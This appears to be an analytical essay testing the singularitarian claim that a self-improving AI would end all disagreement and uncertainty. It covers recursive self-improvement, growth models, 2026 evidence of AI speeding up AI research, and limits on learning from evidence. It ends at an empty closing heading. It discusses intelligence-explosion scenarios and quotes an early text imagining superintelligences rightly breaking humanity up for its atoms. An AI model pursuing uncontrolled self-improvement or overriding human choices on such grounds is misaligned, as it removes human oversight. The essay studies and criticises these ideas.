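# The singularitarian claim that a self-improving AI would overcome all disagreement and uncertainty

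## What did the singularitarians claim, and what does the claim assume?

Singularitarians believe that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable, and they work towards it. The movement took shape around the 1990s, largely on internet mailing lists. It grew from the older idea that an artificial intelligence able to improve its own design might keep doing so until it became a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Some early singularitarians expected such an intellect to understand so much more than people do that human doubts and disagreements would stop mattering. That expectation combines separate claims about how capable an AI can become, how much it could know, and whether knowing more makes minds agree. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

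### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The mechanism comes from the British statistician Irving John Good, who in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an "explosive development in science".

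Good (1965) turned the picture into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process of AIs building successively better AIs is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good did not predict what it would produce. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

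Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" and presented an essay on the subject at a NASA symposium in March 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's argument and adds a reason to expect speed. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations even faster would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

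Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "superintelligence". "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong form, because a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

### What the singularitarians wrote

The Extropian writer Mark Potts coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believed in the concept of a singularity. The Extropians were a branch of transhumanism, which hopes to use technology to take humans past their biological limits. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed the word to people who act to make a singularity more likely. Yudkowsky was the singularitarians' most prolific theorist, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the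 Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996) comes closest to promising omniscience. It describes a step called a Perceptual Transcend. People build complicated ideas out of simple ones, which takes effort. They can recognize a triangle at a glance, for example, but have to work through a proof. After a Perceptual Transcend, the complicated structures of one generation would serve as the simple elements of the next. Anything a human could have invented would be obvious, and anything a human could have understood would be obvious in retrospect. A mind one such step up would perceive all of human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as people now perceive a picture. Yudkowsky called such beings Powers.

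The message then turns to values. Most goals are justified by other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to stop an itch, and minds the itch because evolution made it unpleasant. The chain stops there, because evolution made the itch unpleasant without justifying it. A mind that questioned all its goals would start looking for one that justified itself. Yudkowsky argued that such a goal, if there is one, would hold for every observer, and he concluded: "If our lives have any objective meaning, the Powers will know that." He added that the Powers would be ethical and would not kill us.

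Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) argued in *Singularity Analysis* that "questions of morality are questions of truth" and that truths survive an increase in intelligence better than falsehoods do. He reasoned that if a mind loses an arbitrary goal in any of its redesigns, nothing will bring that goal back, whereas it can rederive a goal that has reasons behind it. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, at least for AIs that humans could design, there is a point beyond which reasoned goals are certain to prevail over arbitrary ones.

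*The Singularitarian Principles* gives the most general argument, under the heading of the "sovereignty of intelligence". Yudkowsky reasoned that anyone who offers a philosophical argument offers something a Neanderthal could never have thought of, and so concedes that earlier, less capable minds got the matter wrong because they lacked it. Present-day humans are presumably in the same position with arguments that nobody has yet found. If humanity is too young a species to know the ultimate grounds for choosing, the sensible thing is to produce more intelligence and let it find them. The document imagines superintelligences that rightly decide to break humanity up for its atoms, and says that humans would agree with them "if we were enhanced to the point where we understood the issues".

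The *Singularitarian FAQ*, edited by Gordon Worley, gives a popular version of the claim. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then designs one twice as fast again in half the time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and the endless series of doublings takes two years in total. Afterwards singularitarians "expect to see general enlightenment and an end to pain and suffering".

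Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought such ideas to a much larger public. In the *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) likewise described an intelligence that improves its own hardware and software in an accelerating loop, but he set a limit on it. He estimated that the universe can support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Some theories would allow 10¹²⁰, and he called all these levels "decidedly finite". He added that such an intelligence might still appear infinite for all practical purposes to people at today's level.

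### How far these texts go

Most of these claims are not that a superintelligence would know everything, and none of them proves that it would. A mind that held every medical journal in view at once would notice connections that no doctor has noticed, and might use them to cure many diseases, but it would not have the result of a trial that nobody has run. Yudkowsky called it an "open question" whether a Power could invent a qualitatively new layer of ideas on top of the old ones. He also said he had thought up the Perceptual Transcend in "maybe thirty seconds". Kurzweil's figure measures calculation, not knowledge.

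The claims about morality are conditional too. The Powers will know the meaning of life if life has an objective meaning, and will act on it if that knowledge can override whatever goals their builders gave them. *Singularity Analysis* allows that there may be more than one ultimate good, and that Powers might settle into permanently opposed camps, though Yudkowsky rated this only "very slightly plausible". He thought it more likely, a "moderate probability", that a superintelligence would become certain that no goal has any value and so stop acting.

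The *Principles* hedge even more. Yudkowsky wrote there that they "surely are not articles of faith". He had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, but now marked that "probably true", and he marked "unknown" whether super-ethical meant anything like kindness. (He later gave up the view that intelligence brings goodness with it.) The document's best-known phrase, that the ideological differences between humans "wouldn't raise a blip", comes from a passage about whether the first group to build the technology would keep the benefits for itself. Yudkowsky answered that so large a force would treat everybody alike, as a tidal wave crosses a pond without regard to what is in it. The phrase sounds like a prediction that ideology will end, but people could go on disagreeing about everything, and under his "Friendly AI" version the machine might even respect each person's choices.

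As for the sovereignty of intelligence, I think it is a good argument for humility and a poor one for final agreement.

The argument has no stopping point, because a superintelligence that took it seriously would have to suppose that a still greater mind would find arguments it had missed. Yudkowsky came close to saying this when he wrote that there were at least as many fundamental arguments left to discover as he had already discovered.

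Vinge's essay makes a different claim. His "opaque wall across the future" was a limit on human foresight, which science-fiction writers ran into when they tried to extrapolate. It implies nothing about what the AI on the far side would know. He did write that the new era could be seen as a time when minds "understand the deepest mysteries", but he offered this as one view, the one that fits "our happiest dreams", and said that from another the era looked like his worst case. It is also hard to promise a good outcome from beings one calls incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's *Sites* (1996), a November announcement, advertised an essay on the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and the futility of discussing life after the Singularity. Fifteen days later he assured the same circle that the Powers would be ethical.

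His best argument that a Power would be incomprehensible to humans is also an argument against its omniscience. He observed in *Singularity Analysis* that a brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses cannot represent the overall behaviour of a process that needs 10¹⁸ states, even if a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out each step. The same is true of any finite mind, including a Power, when the process is sufficiently larger than the mind.

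### Four claims in one

The claim that a self-improving AI would overcome all disagreement and uncertainty is therefore the strongest reading of this literature, and stronger than what its writers committed themselves to. It is still worth testing because weaker versions get their appeal from it and because one can examine its parts separately.

| Claim | What it holds | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
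| Growth | Recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence | Each gain in ability makes a further gain possible, and neither hardware nor the rising difficulty of the work halts the process early |
| Knowledge | The superintelligence is near-omniscient: it knows, or can work out, almost everything that matters to a decision | More thought, data or computing power could remove almost all the uncertainty that matters, at a price the machine can pay |
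| Agreement on facts | Disputes over what is or will be the case come to an end | The evidence is strong enough to bring reasoners together from different starting points, and people who cannot follow the machine's reasoning believe it anyway |
| Agreement on values | Disputes over what is good or ought to be done come to an end | Either there are truths about value that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find and act on, or people's values differ only because their factual beliefs do |

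Of the items in the table, Good's argument supports only growth. Knowledge alone does not produce agreement either. An AI might know whether a chemical causes cancer while half the public refuses to believe the answer. That refusal need not be unreasonable, since people who cannot check the AI's reasoning have to decide whether to trust its makers.

A person can accept growth, or something close to it, and reject the rest. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* is by a writer with "singularitarian" on his business card. He thinks that AI with human-level general intelligence could arrive within a few decades, that progress might then be rapid, and that people would find the result very hard to control. He denies that superintelligence brings "superethics", because clever humans are not reliably good and a machine's idea of the best ethics might have as little room for people as a building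 project has for ants. He also thinks real systems might be "immature" superintelligences, far from omniscient, which fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky's own institute came to a similar view. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, retells Good's argument and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

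### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a rule for reducing one of them

The knowledge claim depends on what sort of uncertainty people mostly face. Some uncertainty is reducible, meaning that more thought, data or computing power could remove it. A computer can quickly calculate the millionth decimal digit of pi. To learn the top card of a shuffled deck, someone has to look at it. Other uncertainty is irreducible and remains however intelligent the reasoner is. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing in the present state of a radioactive atom fixes when it will decay. A physicist can state the exact probability that it will decay in the next hour, and a superintelligence could do no better. Lost evidence can have the same effect. If a medieval farmer's last words left no trace, no historian could recover them, however intelligent.

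For the part that evidence can reduce, the standard account of learning is Bayes's rule. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, one chance for the hypothesis against nine chances against it. The rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The odds before the evidence come from the prior, the probability the reasoner gave the hypothesis at the start. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

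Suppose one in ten of the pumps leaving a factory is faulty, so the prior odds that a given pump is faulty are 1 to 9. A warning light comes on for 90 per cent of faulty pumps and 9 per cent of sound ones, so it is ten times as likely to come on if the pump is faulty. When it comes on, the odds become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53 per cent. Counting gives the same result, since out of 1,000 pumps the light comes on for 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 81 of the 900 sound ones, and 90 to 81 is 10 to 9. Many people expect a much higher probability from a test that catches nine faults in ten, because they forget how many sound pumps there are.

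A more intelligent reasoner can avoid that mistake, think of explanations that others overlook (such as a faulty light) and work out which further test would be most informative. But the rule also requires inputs that reasoning alone does not always supply. If the only available evidence is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however long anyone thinks. The result also depends on the prior, so two inspectors can see the same light, calculate correctly and still disagree. An inspector who began at 1 to 999, believing that this factory almost never makes a bad pump, would multiply by the same ten and end at 10 to 999, or about 1 per cent.

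In the extreme case, someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability can never learn from evidence that it is true, because zero multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still zero. Good was a committed Bayesian and, according to Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we…*, gave the existence of God a small positive probability because, with a disbelief of 100 per cent, not even God's appearance could have changed his mind.

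The rule does not take into account what anyone wants. Two engineers who both arrive at odds of 10 to 9 may still disagree about which risk is worth taking. One may scrap the pump because a failure could flood a hospital basement, while the other may install it because a village has no water today.

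## Would self-improvement carry an AI far beyond human intelligence?

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, so people can now check the growth claim against measurements. Measurements alone do not settle it, because self-improvement that speeds up research today may slow down before AI gets far past human ability. Good did not address this possibility when he argued that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. His argument needs a premise about how much better each machine is than the last.

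### The missing premise

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out an argument that self-improvement would carry an AI far beyond human intelligence. If people build an AI somewhat more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing AIs, so it can design one more intelligent than any they could have designed. That AI can in turn design a more intelligent one, and after enough rounds the result is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For the increases to continue, the argument needs a premise that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. In a later wording, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the thesis is that an increase of a certain size in a system's intelligence yields an increase of the same size in the intelligence of the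 systems it can design.

Suppose human intelligence is set at 100 and people can build a machine at 110, a gain of 10 per cent. If every later generation also gains 10 per cent, the next machines reach 121 and 133, and the 73rd passes a thousand times the human level. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on, the machines never reach 122. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the machines far surpass human intelligence only in the first case.

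The dispute is over what Yudkowsky called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to get faster computers, more computers, or better algorithms. He compared this to the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. If that number is below one, the reaction dies away, and he called the corresponding case for AI an "intelligence fizzle". Returns a little above one would produce steady growth, like that of the world economy, and returns far above one would produce an intelligence explosion. One argument for a fizzle is that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts ten times the effort into improving itself gets only one step further.

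The uranium example also shows why the length of each generation matters. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a multiplication factor of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same factor. The proportionality thesis describes the gain per generation but not how long a generation takes.

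### The growth equation

A common model brings time in with a single equation:

*dI/dt = k · Iᵖ*

Here *I* is the level of intelligence, *dI/dt* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* fixes how much a higher level helps. If *p* is 0.5, a machine four times as intelligent improves twice as fast. If *p* is 1, it improves four times as fast, and if *p* is 1.5, eight times as fast. With *k* = 1 per year and a starting level of 1, the equation gives these levels:

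| | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| *p* = 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| *p* = 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | no finite value |

The formulas for the rows are (1 + t/2)², eᵗ and 1/(1 − t/2)², where *t* is the time in years. The last one divides by zero at two years. The formula for a given *p* does this at some point if and only if *p* is above 1.

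Most of the argument about an intelligence explosion is therefore about *p*. But a low *p* does not keep an AI near the human level forever. With *p* = 0.5, the level passes 1,000 after about 61 years, compared with about seven years when *p* = 1. Superintelligence could arrive without the runaway curve in the bottom row, provided that nothing stops the growth first.

Something would certainly stop the runaway curve. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and he gives a reason it would not, which the equation does not show. Self-improvement happens in rounds, and each round adds a finite amount. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit in before any given date, so the level on that date is finite. The FAQ's endless doublings fit into two years only because its rounds shrink without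 limit. Ord thinks a minimum length is very likely. An AI can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

In Ord's sketch, growth starts at the pace that human researchers set, speeds up as AI shortens each round of improvement, continues for a while at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then levels off. It might level off well short of any limit on intelligence because training data runs out or silicon chips can't get any better.

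He also points out that *p* is hard to define because intelligence has no agreed unit. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. The same progress has *p* = 0 on the rating scale and *p* = 1 on the odds scale. Switching to a logarithm never changes whether the curve reaches infinity by some date, but no real system is likely to do that. Two people who disagree about *p* may first need to check that they are using the same measure.

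### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. One example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that such a claim starts out improbable, so it needs very strong evidence, and past acceleration is not enough. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model extrapolated it to infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

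Thorstad's second objection is that research uses up its easy discoveries. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold, and the industry compensated by greatly increasing staff and spending. Thorstad sees no reason why AI research should be an exception.

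The best reply concedes the pattern and asks where the extra researchers come from. Chip firms had to hire theirs. An AI that makes AI software twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of itself on the same computers, so the workforce grows along with the technology. Ord sets out a version of the growth equation for this case, with efficiency in place of intelligence, in which

*p = 1 + λ − β*

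The first new term, *λ*, measures how much of an increase in research labour turns into progress. It is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the progress, and lower if they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The second, *β*, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5, *p* is 1.3 and growth runs away. If *β* is 1 instead, *p* is 0.8 and growth slows in percentage terms. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that *β* is above zero, but they do not show that it is greater than *λ* for AI research.

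Some sceptics dispute *λ* instead. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the more agents and computing power a laboratory puts on a problem, the more of the effort is lost or repeated. Ord notes that even a runaway result here would be an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which is different from an explosion in how intelligent each worker is. A million copies of a competent researcher could get a great deal done without any of them having an idea that the original couldn't have had.

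### One machine or a whole economy?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over a different question, whether one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. Their blog posts were later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden take-off by a single AI. Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead, though he had earlier predicted that machine intelligence would make the world economy double in a month to a year.

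Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at making better tools that it expects to outgrow the rest of the economy. Investors would be right to be wary. His nearest historical case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer behind the mouse, who set out to build tools that would make his own team better at building tools. Other people took up many of Engelbart's ideas, but his laboratory did not take over the industry. In Hanson's view, innovation comes from many small improvements in many places, and a group that cuts itself off from others' improvements falls behind.

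Yudkowsky answered that the economic record comes from humans, who could never reinvest in their own minds. Farming, science and computers all produced compound returns, but nobody used those returns to enlarge human brains or speed up their neurons. He argued that an AI could do the equivalent. He also cited evolution as evidence that large gains in ability had not required exponentially more work, since going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The next step may also be much harder or much easier for engineers than the last one was for natural selection.

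Evidence from the AI industry in 2026 partly supports each of them. Progress has needed thousands of people and vast purchases of chips from other firms, as Hanson would expect. But companies also use their best models in their own research before anyone outside can buy them. The difference matters for the larger claim because, if Hanson is right, there will be many powerful AIs with different owners and different information, and no single intellect whose verdict could end disagreements.

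### What one laboratory's records show

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the closest outside look so far at AI self-improvement in practice. Its researchers spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of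 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed how uncertain that share was. The models mostly assisted people, though METR saw some signs that they would soon contribute more on their own. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model sped up their own work by as much as twelvefold. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

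The result may be too high, because the index favors tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It may also be too low, because automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

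Readers cannot judge most of this for themselves, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some researchers at rival companies were unconvinced, partly because Anthropic's spending on computing power appeared to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

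*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found an earlier speed-up in progress on three of four measures. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method like this can raise the rate of progress once without making every later improvement easier.

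### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

None of these findings gives a value for *p*. An AI can double the pace of research and still depend on people and new chips for every further gain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a stronger condition, in which AI's contribution alone keeps progress accelerating while human labour and training compute stay fixed. Progress meets this condition if a 1 per cent increase in the efficiency of AI software raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. In the simple growth equation, *p* is the percentage rise in speed. The researchers add that the loop can weaken as it runs. For instance, if AI agents cannot judge which ideas are worth trying, a shortage of human researchers could hold the work back.

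The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relied partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which reported how often the company's models completed research tasks inside the company. Unaided, the models succeeded on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas on public coding benchmarks they matched that rate on tasks of several hours. A research project involves many such tasks. At 86 per cent each, an AI would get twenty in a row right about one time in twenty, unless it noticed and fixed its mistakes. Naam also noted that a chart from Anthropic showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks, but completing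 none autonomously. He argued that returns were diminishing, that each further gain would need exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign yet of progress speeding up.

METR's report undercut the last point within two months, at least for Anthropic. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reviews the exchange and contrasts Naam's view with an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many discoveries within reach of anyone persistent enough, so it could change just as suddenly. In support of Naam, Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before and that ideas in the field are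 probably getting harder to find.

The size of Naam's gap is also uncertain. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but by a much smaller margin. They estimated that to sustain the loop, each extra point on a general index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Since coding agents arrived, each point had raised it by about 9 per cent, which is short by less than a factor of two, and the return was increasing. Both calculations depend on unreliable inputs, such as engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and the large disagreement between two careful estimates is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

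Better data might not settle this question soon. Ord shows that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of growth whether it will run away, because that depends on how the feedback loop behaves at levels no one has reached. Evidence from 2026 makes it hard to deny that AI is speeding up its own development. It is still uncertain whether the process could continue without growing human effort and chip supplies, and at what level it would stop rising.

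### Ability at what?

Self-improvement could make an AI far better than people in a few domains without making it a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimizing AI software, from the "broad" ones that most useful work requires. Much recent training depends on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Naam thinks AI already has narrow superintelligence in games and is reaching it in formal mathematics, where machines can produce and check unlimited practice problems. Nobody can check a foreign policy or a theory of ageing that way. An AI that became far better at AI research might discover how to learn such things from scarcer feedback. That is the most plausible route from narrow to broad ability, but the growth equation does not guarantee that the route exists.

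If self-improvement took machines to a thousand times the human level on some reasonable scale, they could work faster than human experts and solve problems that none of them can. But that figure would measure performance, and nothing in the argument shows how much the machines would know. Ord warns that discussions of self-improvement sometimes assume that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient. He writes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world.

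The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly complained that people picture superintelligence as "perfect omniscience" at the top of a scale that runs up from animals. Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument doesn't depend on this picture. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point pass human beings. Even if each of these comparisons is correct, we can't infer from them how much GPT-9 will know.

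## Can more intelligence make up for missing evidence?

A self-improving AI would begin with the evidence people have already collected. If that evidence supports far more conclusions than anyone has drawn from it, a superintelligence could learn a great deal just by thinking. Otherwise, it would need new measurements, as people do. The best-known argument for the first view is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

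### A message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, in a pattern that encodes binary digits. They stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits, and another batch arrives every ten years. Physicists work out that each batch is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the third picture they have a good theory of how the objects move. The senders, who live in that other universe, are slow and not very intelligent. The humans have years to think for every moment that passes in the senders' universe, and they eventually build machines of their own there. The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the senders stand for people today.

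Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He then claimed that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. It was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's mechanics might rank higher, but the machine would be directly considering it. People have argued about this claim ever since.

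Yudkowsky accepted that there are limits to what can be learned from evidence. One binary digit, or bit, can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and it provides no information about a quantity it is not correlated with. But he pointed out that a limit can be very high, as it is for the power of a supernova. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility in a million, and 300 can identify one item in a collection larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Three uncompressed frames from a cheap colour webcam contain about 22 million bits.

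Even this story, written to show how far thinking can go, includes a question that thinking alone could not settle. After ten years of work on the first picture, the physicists on a planet full of Einsteins still have two leading theories, one of a five-dimensional space and one of a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. They can decide between the two only when they receive the first 128 bits of the second picture.

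### The ideal learner behind the claim

Yudkowsky measured his physicists against Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the data. The learner starts with every possible program and gives each a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler hypotheses start out more probable. It updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule as data come in, and predicts by averaging the programs' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

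Suppose one program is 100 bits long and treats a stream of binary digits as coin tosses. Another is 120 bits long and contains a law that predicts every digit correctly. The shorter program starts out 2²⁰ (about a million) times more probable. But it gives each digit a probability of one half, while the longer program gives it a probability of 1, so each digit doubles the odds in favour of the law. After 20 digits the two programs are equally probable, and after 30 the one with the law is about a thousand times more probable.

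A law that takes *n* extra bits to write down therefore needs only about *n* bits of the right evidence to make up for them. The basic equations of physics are short. Einstein's fit on one line for anyone who already has the mathematics of curved spaces, and a program that stated them might need a few thousand bits. By that count, 22 million bits looks like plenty. Solomonoff also proved that the expected sum of the learner's squared errors over an endless stream of digits is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. No computer could carry out the method in full, and its results depend partly on the language the programs are written in, but it shows how little data a simple law can require.

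A learner that starts with every computable hypothesis is already considering general relativity before the first frame arrives. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore true of this learner, but the apple has nothing to do with it. It matters more whether the three frames would make general relativity more probable.

Solomonoff's guarantee covers only the data the learner receives. A learner that only ever sees falling apples can predict them almost perfectly from the rule that they speed up at a constant rate, but it could remain ignorant of planets forever.

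### What three frames contain

At 30 frames per second, three frames span 1/15 of a second. An apple released at the first frame has fallen about 0.5 cm by the second and 2.2 cm by the third. From those three positions the AI can calculate an acceleration, but it can't check whether the acceleration is constant, because three positions always fit some constant acceleration. To test that, it would need at least a fourth frame, by which time the apple has fallen about 4.9 cm.

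At the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by about 7 parts in 10 billion. For an apple that falls 2.2 cm, the difference is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ m, about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If very good software can locate the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre, this difference is nearly seven million times smaller than the measurement error, and the likelihood ratio differs from 1 only in about the seventh decimal place. An AI that gave Einstein's theory odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to Newton's before the apple fell would give almost exactly the same odds afterwards.

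A perfect camera would hardly help, because relativity makes the apple fall very slightly faster, and Newton's theory predicts the same fall if gravity is very slightly stronger. To tell the two theories apart, the AI would need to know the strength of the Earth's gravity to ten significant figures from some other source.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the passage in 2023 and argued that the frames would not even lead to Newton's law of gravity. That law holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel and show no sign of attraction. The force between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose that there is an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the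 picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but as titotal observes, nobody does such an experiment by accident. Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

The essay also invites readers to work out general relativity from one picture of an apple and one of grass. It later reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that includes neither relativity nor Newtonian gravity.

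Several replies to this have some force. One is that titotal tests a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal asks whether the machine would give relativity a decent probability, while Yudkowsky claimed only that it would be a live hypothesis. Another is that Newton's theory may not deserve its head start. It seems simpler to people who learned it at school, but to a mind familiar with the geometry of curved spaces, Einstein's might be about as simple. A third is that a photograph shows more than a falling object. Shadows, reflections and drops of water are evidence about light, and the theory of light led Einstein to relativity.

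The accelerating spaceship is a better clue to general relativity than titotal allows. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, because everything in the box falls at the same rate. A superintelligence that saw two different objects fall together might well have the same idea. But Newton's theory also predicts this, so the observation would give the AI a reason to work out general relativity but little reason to believe it.

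A camera limits what an AI can learn from light. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. Within about 25 years, scientists were reading the answer from dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. The information had been reaching the Earth all along, which supports Yudkowsky's view of how much people miss. But the scientists needed a prism to spread the light out, and they had to heat known elements in a laboratory to find out which lines belonged to which. A webcam reduces the spectrum to three numbers per pixel, and no amount of thought can recover the lines from those numbers.

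### What self-improvement can and cannot improve

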